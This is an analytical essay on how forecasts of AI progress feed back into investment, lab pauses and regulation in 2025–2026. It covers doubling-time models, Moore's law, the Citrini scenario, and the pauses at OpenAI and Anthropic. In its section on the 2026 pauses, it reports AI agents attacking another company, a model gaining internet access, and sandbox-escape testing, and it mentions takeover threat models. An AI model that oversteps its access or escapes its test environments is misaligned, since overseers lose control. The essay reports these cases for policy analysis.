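The Lucas critique shows when the defense fails. Let d be the doubling time and λ the rule by which people respond to AI progress, so that

d = θ(λ)

For example, the rule might be that companies triple their spending on compute whenever the last system earned enough to justify it. As long as they follow this rule, their reactions are a stable part of the trend. If they switch to another, such as training the next system only after outside evaluators have approved the last, d changes. The old curve cannot show by how much, because nobody was following the new rule when METR collected the data.

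The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests another break in late 2025. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI's help with research, so the change does not prove that people now respond differently. But a slope that changes this much within a few years is not a structural parameter, whatever the cause. The forecasters have responded by re-estimating it often, as the econometricians Lucas criticized did. This helps them predict the next few months but not compare policies over several years.

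The trend cannot reflect responses that have never happened. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. If governments attached restrictions to such triggers, the restrictions would take effect all at once, having had no effect on the earlier data. The same would be true of a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for one in 2026 and several rival laboratories supported him, but METR's curve is based on years when laboratories were competing.

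### How a forecast could move the date either way

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a modeler wants to know when an AI system will have a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His estimate was for tasks that a system completes 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50 percent. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each.

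Suppose a forecaster publishes a date 28 months away, based on seven doublings of four months each. If investors conclude that a fortune is within reach and their money shortens each doubling to three months, the seven doublings take 21 months, seven fewer than she predicted. If laboratories and governments are alarmed and their restraint lengthens each doubling to six months, the doublings take 42 months, 14 more than she predicted. She left out both responses because her curve doesn't account for people's behavior.

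The two responses could also happen one after the other. Investors might speed up the first four doublings to three months each, and governments might then slow the last three to six months each. The total would be 30 months. Her forecast of 28 months would look accurate, and she might conclude that nobody had reacted to it.

She could instead try to publish a fixed-point forecast. Suppose people have so far expected the milestone in 40 months, and that each month by which her forecast is shorter adds 0.1 month to the doubling time, because people become more cautious. If F is her forecast in months, the actual time is

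7 × [4 + 0.1(40 − F)] = 56 − 0.7F

A forecast of 28 months leads to an actual time of 36.4. The forecast that stays correct is 32.9.

Now suppose that a shorter forecast mainly attracts money, so that each month takes 0.05 month off the doubling time. The actual time is then

7 × [4 − 0.05(40 − F)] = 14 + 0.35F

A forecast of 28 months leads to an actual time of 23.8 months, and the forecast that stays correct once people react to it is 21.5 months. To choose between 32.9 and 21.5, she has to know whether caution or money will have the larger effect. She can't learn this from her data, because people expected 40 months until she published, and at F = 40 both equations give a doubling time of four months.

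## How investors respond to technology forecasts: Moore's law, AI spending and the sell-off of February 2026

A forecast of rapid progress can draw money into a technology or scare investors away from companies that the technology might ruin. The best-documented case of a forecast attracting investment is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals.

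Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, made the forecast in a 1965 magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. The number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest had roughly doubled every year, and he extended the trend for another ten years. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so he expected chips with about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years from about 1980, which multiplies the number by 32 in a decade.

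By 1996 Moore was calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). Every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't stay close to the curve. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association had published a technology roadmap that took Moore's law as its baseline, so that companies, investors and governments could plan their research around the same dates.

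Shared dates matter because no chipmaker can build a new generation of chips alone. It needs finer printing machines, purer materials and new design software, mostly from other companies. Suppose a new generation takes at least 20 months, however much anyone spends. A supplier that finishes before the others has paid for a product that nobody can use yet, so each supplier aims for the date when it expects the rest to be ready. If the roadmap gives 24 months, they all aim for 24, and the new chips arrive in 24. If it gives 30, the chips arrive in 30. If it gives 15, the suppliers miss the date and the chips arrive in 20. When the roadmap's forecast is F months, the actual time is

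T(F) = max(F, 20)

Every forecast of 20 months or more is then a fixed-point forecast, meaning that it stays accurate after people respond to it, so whoever writes the roadmap partly chooses the pace. Competition pushes the pace up, because a company that is ready in 24 months takes customers from one that needs 30.

Keeping up with Moore's law became much more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each achieving as much as one does today, a doubling would take about 36 years instead of two. That exaggerates the slowdown, since fewer researchers would have used up the easy improvements more slowly. But it shows that the doubling time was never a structural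 parameter, because it depended on companies spending more every year.

### Would the trend have happened anyway?

Rising research effort does not prove that companies were following the forecast, because the chip market was also growing and chipmakers would have spent more on research in any growing market. Moore also drew his first line through data from years before anyone had heard of his law, so at least the early part of the trend did not depend on the forecast.

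To tell whether a forecast coordinated the industry or the trend would have happened anyway, a researcher needs cases where the forecast changed but the technology and the demand for chips did not. If a roadmap shortened the interval between chip generations for reasons unrelated to engineering, and suppliers then delivered sooner, the forecast must have caused some of the speedup. Research budgets are another test, because a company that treats the curve as a target should spend more when it falls behind and less when it gets ahead, while one that simply invests its profits should spend more when sales rise. The researcher could also compare parts of the industry that a roadmap covered with similar parts that had none.

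Moore had led one of the most important companies in the industry, so his remark is good evidence of what executives were thinking. It doesn't show how much more slowly chips would have improved if he had never published his article.

### The forecasts behind the data centers

AI companies plan with a different kind of forecast, called a scaling law, which relates a model's training error to the amount of compute and data used to train it. Each doubling of compute or data lowers the error by about the same fraction. If that fraction is 3 percent, a company that multiplies its compute by eight (three doublings) can expect about 9 percent less error.

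Moore's law takes only the date as an input, whereas an executive can use a scaling law to predict what she will get for her money. The forecast is conditional, and she can meet the condition by paying for the compute. But the scaling law doesn't predict what customers will pay for a system that makes 9 percent fewer errors of this kind. For that she needs a second, much less reliable forecast of what the system will be able to do and who will want it.

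Companies have committed very large sums based on such forecasts. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues estimated that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Romero (2026) reports in *The Stock Market Has No Idea What's Coming* that in February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, projected capital spending of $185 billion for the year, Amazon $200 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. He put the total for the largest technology companies at $650 billion, most of it for AI. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that the four largest spenders had raised their plans to about $725 billion, compared with $410 billion in 2025.

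Sarma and colleagues call this spending an implicit forecast that AI will soon transform the economy, but they warn that a company may build data centers mainly because it fears a rival. Suppose an executive thinks a $150 billion investment has a 20 percent chance of leading to transformative AI, and that her company would lose $1 trillion if a competitor got there first. The expected loss from staying out is $200 billion, more than the investment, so she builds even though she thinks the investment will probably fail. Her spending therefore doesn't mean that she expects transformative AI soon.

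Sarma and colleagues also point out that the companies that spend the most tend to make the boldest predictions, so their spending is not independent evidence for those predictions.

### From expectations to compute and back

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better. Companies have to pay for a data center before it earns anything, so the loop also depends on expectations.

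Let f be the revenue that AI companies expect next year. Suppose they spend k dollars on data centers for each dollar of expected revenue, and each dollar of data centers brings in v dollars of revenue. Actual revenue is then

R(f) = k·v·f

If k is 2 and v is 0.5, every forecast comes true. A forecast of $50 billion leads to $100 billion of data centers and $50 billion of revenue, and a forecast of $500 billion would also come true. If v is 0.6, a forecast of $100 billion leads to $120 billion of revenue, which encourages companies to raise their forecasts and build more. If v is 0.4, the same forecast leads to only $80 billion. If companies then forecast $80 billion, they get $64 billion, and investment and revenue keep falling with each new forecast.

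In reality v varies. The first customers are the ones with the most to gain from AI, so v probably falls as spending grows. Better systems can raise it again by attracting customers who had no use for the earlier ones. Whether AI investment is a bubble depends largely on which effect is stronger, and companies will have ordered several years' worth of chips and buildings before they find out.

### Signs of a bubble and the evidence from revenue

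The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. According to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, by February 2026 American shares cost more than 40 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years, a level they have rarely reached. In November, Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, said that his staff were modeling three scenarios for AI, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). In one, AI's payoff disappoints investors and share prices fall, but another is a productivity boom, so his statement was weaker than a warning.

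Critics also worry about suppliers that finance their own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit, but it has only got its own money back, and it has $3 billion less cash than before. Its profit consists of shares in the laboratory, which will keep their value only if the laboratory finds customers of its own. An investor who treats the $10 billion in sales as evidence of demand for AI is partly measuring the chipmaker's optimism. The arrangement resembles the lending booms that Soros described, in which lending improves the figures that lenders use to judge whether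 loans are safe.

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers are paying. You and Bye report that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Companies of that size have hardly ever grown so fast. Financing between suppliers and laboratories cannot explain this growth, because the revenue comes from users.

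You and Bye caution that Anthropic's figure is inflated relative to OpenAI's, because when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share. They add that growth may have slowed during 2026, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. They also think coding tools may have caused a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did earlier.

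Revenue of $105 billion is still small beside planned spending of $725 billion, though the comparison is rough because data centers last for years and also run the builders' other businesses. The revenue shows that there is some demand for the product, but not that customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the data centers. Another year of fast revenue growth might not settle that question.

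Investors became much more doubtful in the autumn. From October 6 to November 20, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq index 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). Yet in mid-November analysts still expected Nvidia's quarterly earnings to be 90 percent higher than a year before (Financial Express, *Wall Street reels from AI selloff as Nvidia earnings, Anthropic IPO loom*, 2026). Doubts about the payoff from data centers were only one cause. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* also lists Nvidia losing and reinstating its chief executive within two weeks, proposed tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates.

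### A scenario from the year 2028

Nine months earlier, some investors had reacted to the opposite fear, that AI would work too well. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. Its preface called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, compared with 4.3 percent in January 2026, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from a peak in October 2026.

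The crisis begins when companies replace office workers with AI. They spend the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. In the scenario, according to Fortune (2026), white-collar workers account for about three-quarters of Americans' discretionary spending, so a 10 percent fall in their spending lowers the total by 7.5 percent. Other companies then lose sales and look for savings of their own.

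In the memo's scenario, the damage spreads to lenders. Borrowers with excellent credit records lose their salaries and default on mortgages in a $13 trillion market, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Software companies default on their debts because their customers use AI to write their own programs. The memo's term for the result is "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of computers and never reaches ordinary consumers. AI agents also hurt companies that rely on fees, such as card networks and delivery apps, by finding cheaper ways to pay and order.

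### Monday, February 23

The memo circulated widely among traders over the weekend. When markets opened on Monday, shares in many of the companies it had named fell sharply. American Express lost 7.2 percent and the food delivery company DoorDash lost 6.6 percent, according to The Daily Upside's *Hypothetical AI Doomsday Scenario Lights Up Wall Street's HALO Trade* (2026). Bloomberg wrote in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which had also reminded its audience from time to time that it was fiction.

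Investors had other news to consider that day. President Trump was replacing tariffs that had recently been struck down with new global ones. Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that banks still run on IBM's computers, and IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000. *Το τρίπτυχο που πυροδότησε scare trade σε μετοχές εταιρειών delivery*, on the Greek business site Insider.gr, also reports that the author Nassim Taleb warned investors to prepare for bankruptcies among software companies, and that shares in the investment firms KKR and Blackstone fell by at least 6 percent.

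| | Fall on February 23 | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | Tariffs |
| Dow Jones | 1.7% | Tariffs, IBM's fall |
| IBM | 13.2% | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| A large software fund | 4.7% | Anthropic's tools, Taleb's warning |
| KKR and Blackstone | At least 6% | Existing fears about loans to software companies |
| American Express | 7.2% | Tariffs, general worry about AI |
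| DoorDash | 6.6% | Tariffs, general worry about AI |

IBM fell mainly in response to an event, Anthropic's release of a COBOL tool that competed with part of IBM's business. The falls in American Express and DoorDash are better evidence that investors responded to the memo. Citrini had described how AI could hurt both companies, and the COBOL tool had nothing to do with them, yet their shares fell six or seven times as far as the S&P 500. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI tools spark tech stock meltdown* (2026), American Express was down 13 percent for the year after that Monday, so about half of its loss came in one day.

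Software shares had been falling long before the memo. Romero reported on February 6 that the software companies in the S&P 500 had lost about $830 billion in value since January 28, after Anthropic released tools for legal, financial and marketing work. ServiceNow, a business software company, was down 34 percent for the year by February 24. If it fell as much as the software fund on Monday, it was already down about 31 percent before that day. Many investors already believed a less detailed version of Citrini's story, which probably made them more willing to sell.

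If American Express would otherwise have fallen 1 percent with the rest of the market, the memo could account for at most about 6 percentage points of its fall. The true effect was probably smaller, because investors were already selling any company that AI seemed to threaten. The memo could explain only part of the whole index's 1 percent fall, which was an ordinary move for one day. A researcher could make a better estimate with minute-by-minute prices, by checking whether American Express fell when the market opened or only after Anthropic's announcement, and by comparing the companies in the memo with similar ones that Citrini left out.

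### The rebuttal from Citadel Securities

On February 24, the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). It pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year and that the share of people using generative AI daily at work was steady. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, because companies take time to reorganize and the last users gain the least.

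Citadel's more interesting arguments are about responses that could stop the spiral. If companies replace workers quickly, they need more compute, which raises its price. Suppose an employee does a task for $50 and AI does it for $20. As more companies switch, the price of compute climbs until AI also costs $50, and the remaining companies keep their employees. Citadel also expects that democratic governments would use regulation and public spending to prevent the worst outcomes. It cites Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would bring a fifteen-hour working week. Productivity rose as he expected, but people chose to consume more instead of working much less.

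The compute argument is weaker over several years than over several months. Technology companies were planning to spend $650 billion in 2026, largely to increase the supply of compute, and newer systems may need less of it for the same task. If next year's system needs a third as much, the cost of the task falls from $50 to about $17. The job postings are also weak evidence against the scenario, since its worst events are set two years later.

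Citadel's accounting argument is also less decisive than it sounds. Someone must buy any additional output, so output cannot boom while total spending collapses. But the buyers need not be the people who lost their jobs, so spending on data centers could rise while households cut back and default on their mortgages. Lichtenberg notes that something similar happened in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause". Citadel did show that Citrini's scenario requires several unlikely things to happen together, including very fast adoption and almost no government response.

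### Share prices and AI development

The S&P 500 recovered from February's fall. It dropped below its starting level for the year on February 23, but in mid-November it was still up by roughly a tenth, even after weeks of heavy selling. An index of chipmakers' shares more than doubled between January and mid-June, according to Financial Express. These figures do not show whether American Express or DoorDash recovered, so we cannot tell from them whether investors decided that the memo had been a false alarm.

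There is no sign that the memo slowed AI development. In the following months the largest technology companies raised their spending plans, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic continued to grow. This is unsurprising, because the risk that a company will lose customers to AI is a reason to sell its shares but not to build fewer data centers. An investor who fully believed the memo could have sold American Express and bought chipmakers. The memo could also have encouraged some companies to adopt AI sooner. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang responded that shopping through AI agents would transform the industry, which would have to adapt.

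Romero describes investors in February 2026 who sold software shares because they expected AI to be very powerful, and sold shares of data center builders because they expected the spending not to pay off. A Bank of America analyst called these beliefs "internally inconsistent", but they can both be true. AI could ruin software companies by making programs very cheap, while competition keeps AI companies from earning much on the technology.

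Investors who doubt that the spending will pay off are more likely to slow AI development than those who fear that AI will work too well. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, lost 10.6 percent on November 25, and Anthropic, which had gone public the week before, lost 7 percent. When share prices are low, a company that sells new shares to pay for compute can buy less with each one, and lenders become more careful, so k in the earlier example falls. Companies then build fewer data centers and earn less revenue, and the doubts look justified even if v has not changed. Alphabet and Microsoft are less exposed because they can pay for much of their construction out of profits from other businesses.

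The autumn sell-off also makes it hard to judge Citrini's scenario by its outcome. In the memo, the S&P 500 peaks in October 2026, and American technology shares did begin a steep fall that month. The matching dates don't show that Citrini foresaw it, because the memo's crash happens when AI is so capable that it destroys its customers' incomes, whereas many of the investors selling in November doubted that AI would earn back its cost.

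## How AI laboratories and governments responded in 2025 and 2026

Investors can make AI cheaper or more expensive to develop, but laboratories decide when to train the next system, and governments can order them to stop. There are two opposing views of how laboratories and governments will react as AI improves. The restraint hypothesis is that they will slow down because fast progress causes so many problems. The acceleration hypothesis is that forecasts of a close race will lead each of them to hurry.

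### Frictions that grow with speed

Soon after the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued for the restraint hypothesis in *Homeostatic AI Progress*. A homeostatic system keeps itself stable, just as the body regulates its temperature. Leicht expects three kinds of friction to increase as AI progress speeds up.

One is organizational. A laboratory whose products suddenly become popular has to hire people for marketing, legal work and reliability, and the larger company may lose the culture that produced its breakthroughs. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three.

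He also expects a shortage of compute. Chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so by 2025 companies had mostly determined how much compute they would have in 2027. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers. If AI agents can work twice as long as before and customers use them twice as much, demand quadruples to 160 units. Even if models need only a third as much compute for the same work, serving customers takes 53 units, which leaves 47 for research instead of 60.

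The third friction is public backlash, which Leicht expects to be stronger the faster AI spreads. Weaving machines arrived suddenly and led to violent uprisings, while farming mechanized slowly enough for many workers to move to cities and find other jobs.

All three frictions are responses to events, because they depend on AI that people are already using. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project agreed that the frictions were real but expected the most important development to happen out of public view, before AI had spread much further. It thought this phase would last about a year and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying until then. Leicht had anticipated this reply, arguing that laboratories would soon need sums comparable to a sizable part of a large country's output, and that nobody would provide them without seeing AI succeed in wide use.

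Leicht sums up his argument with Amontons' first law, a rule from physics by which friction is proportional to load. But proportional friction would not hold progress steady. Let V be the speed of AI progress without friction, v the actual speed and c the friction for each unit of actual speed:

v = V − cv, so v = V/(1 + c)

If c is 0.5, AI that would have advanced by 12 units a year (V) advances by 8. If AI's help with research then doubles V to 24, actual progress also doubles, to 16. The AI Futures Project made a similar point about recessions and tariffs, which it expected to lower growth by a constant percentage. The pace stays roughly constant only if friction grows faster than progress. That could happen if a government tolerated AI up to some level of capability and then banned further training.

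### *AI 2027* and the value of a lead

The acceleration hypothesis depends on how much a lead is worth, and a lead is worth more when AI improves faster. If time horizons double every four months, a laboratory six months ahead has systems that can do tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. If horizons double every two months, the tasks are eight times as long. A forecast of faster progress therefore gives the leader more reason to protect its lead and the rival more reason to catch up.

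Researchers at the AI Futures Project believe that AI will improve so fast that a small lead in time will become a big gap in capability. But their forecast, *AI 2027*, has two endings, Race and Slowdown. In the Race ending, an AI system uses politics and persuasion to get the outcome it wants. Someone who trusts the forecast could decide to hurry or to slow down, depending on whether she fears a rival or the AI more.

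Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website, and its authors had given talks at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. They also invited people who work on AI policy to take part in a wargame. This attention cannot show whether anyone trained a model sooner or later because of the scenario.

One critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the decisive phase until the 2030s. The group replied that each shock was unlikely, so none belonged in a scenario made up of likely events. If each has a 30 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A scenario built from the most likely event at every step can therefore leave out all delays even when some delay is likely. For this reason,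 the group's median date was later than the date in its scenario.

The group has since moved from forecasts toward recommendations. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. On September 30, a member of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee.

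### The pauses of 2026

By then, several laboratories had begun to hold back. The table lists the main decisions and the reasons the companies or their leaders gave.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold | An incident, a capability finding and fast internal progress |
| September 12 | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | AI's growing role in AI research, the same incident and a forecast |
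| September 20 | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models | A further incident |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks | Precaution |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it explained that AI agents it was testing had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. It also cited early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published this account.

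After the pause, OpenAI would still have to run its new monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. This friction differs from the three kinds Leicht described because it comes from how AI systems behave during training and testing. Leicht and the AI Futures Project had disagreed about whether laboratories could avoid friction by keeping their systems to themselves. The July incident slowed development even though it happened during internal testing.

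In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the July incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. Amodei acknowledged that the incident had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the internet. He was therefore responding both to an event and to his own forecast.

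Amodei also explained why he had opposed a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not act very coherently or deceive people much, so he thought researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, the best time to slow down depends on how capable the models are, and a forecast published years earlier would have been a poor reason to stop.

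OpenAI's second halt in training began after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its own test environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on October 1. It announced the restart only on October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders could have believed for three extra weeks that training had stopped. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

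OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a response to something that had not happened. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It reassigned more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build more powerful ones. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had announced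 two improved models on November 9 (Sambad English, *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*). Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

Most of the stated reasons are events, and the only forecasts among them are the companies' own. Published forecasts may still have had some influence. In November, the month Anthropic had planned to start training, METR released its report on the company and the AI Futures Project published forecasts with earlier dates. Anthropic had seen much of METR's evidence before the public did, so even the exact order of these announcements would not show which one mattered.

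### What governments did

Governments have done less than the laboratories to slow AI. On September 29, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a voluntary agreement to "self-police" AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as employees. But the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

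The European Union and California both have binding rules. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In 2025 the AI Futures Project called the code the world's first regulation of frontier AI. Anthropic wrote a safety framework for California's law, SB 53, that is separate from its main policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies can write one document for the law and keep another for real use. He worries that they could also game the risk reports that Amodei wants Congress to require.

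Leicht had thought it extremely likely that the Trump administration would crack down on AI once AI disrupted people's lives. So far it has not, and Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation. Leicht also predicted that if the administration did nothing, its opponents would gain from the issue, and there is more evidence for this. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* calls AI perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. It reports that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. But the election result is weak evidence about AI because at least three other causes mattered more.

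The backlash is still far from producing a law. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. In June, Amodei had compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

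The new Congress has several proposals to consider. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, followed a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and set out four options. The first is a mandatory temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. Amodei's November essay calls for a law that could block the training or release of a model if safety has not kept up. He suggests that companies should at first wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

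*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), one of the AI Futures Project's November proposals, calls for companies to report regularly how they use their compute and for outside auditors to check the reports. Otherwise a company could promise to slow down but continue the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), another of the proposals, gives the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute to make AI more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. Larsen and Dean would cap the first share at 15 percent from January 2027 and move the excess to customers, safety research and safeguards.

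They estimate that this would delay rapid AI self-improvement by roughly a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent a disaster. Their plan would deliberately shift compute away from research, which Leicht expected customers' demand to do anyway. If he is right about demand, the cap would cost companies less than it seems, because they could sell much of the compute they moved.

### How much restraint can a competitor afford?

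In this record, people cite competition mainly as a reason not to go further. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued for speed more bluntly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If that is right and China's pace does not depend on America's, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between a sixth and a quarter of the lead.

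ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the second condition. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, so they have less to copy when American companies hold back new ones. If this copying adds six months of progress and American laboratories keep each model private for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of newer models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

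Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16, so the estimate is rough. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and both use 64 percent of their compute for research that makes AI more capable. If only the United States adopted the 15 percent cap on this research, it would still devote 1.35 units to it, about twice China's 0.64.

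But American compute is divided among rival companies. If five equal companies had 1.8 units each, the cap would lower each one's research compute from 1.15 units to 0.27. A Chinese project that pooled the whole country's compute would then have more than twice as much as any of them, up from much less before the cap. Parrack raises this objection to his own argument. The country as a whole has enough of a compute advantage to slow down, but each company's safety margin also depends on whether American companies could combine their efforts in an emergency.

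In the United States, a company that slows down alone can lose customers and researchers to rivals. Amodei wants laboratories to agree on common limits, but he warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. He also claims that competition can spread safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

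Anthropic's critics doubt that a leading company can judge the right pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and argues that the industry should not regulate itself. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races to stay ahead so that it can set an example, which pushes its rivals to race too. The November delay is some evidence that the company will accept a disadvantage, since it gave up at least six weeks without requiring others to do the same. But it had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, so waiting was easier for it than for a company short of money.

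### Would a slowdown show in the data?

A large enough slowdown should eventually lower measures of progress such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the pauses of 2026 were very short. If the best score on the index normally rises by 15 points a year, stopping every laboratory for 11 days would leave it about half a point lower than it would have been, and stopping them for six weeks would leave it 1.7 points lower. The best score also rises in jumps, when a new model comes out. If each jump were three points, a new record would come about every 73 days, and a release can easily slip by two weeks for reasons unrelated to safety.

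The laboratories paused at different times, and a pause at OpenAI would not show up in the best score if another company had the strongest model. They also release models long after training them. Anthropic will start the main training of its next model in January 2027 at the earliest, so the delay cannot affect the index until later that year. Shelving a finished model is different because it can hold down the public score while the company's private capability keeps growing.

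Even a longer record would not show what would have happened without the pauses, because they came while AI was speeding up its own development. Suppose progress would have risen from 15 points a year to 25, and the pauses limited it to 20. Someone who compared the years before and after would see faster progress and might conclude that the pauses had failed, although they had halved the increase. Someone could also make the opposite mistake and credit the pauses if progress slows in 2027, when the cause could be a shortage of money, since AI companies' share prices fell steeply in October and November.

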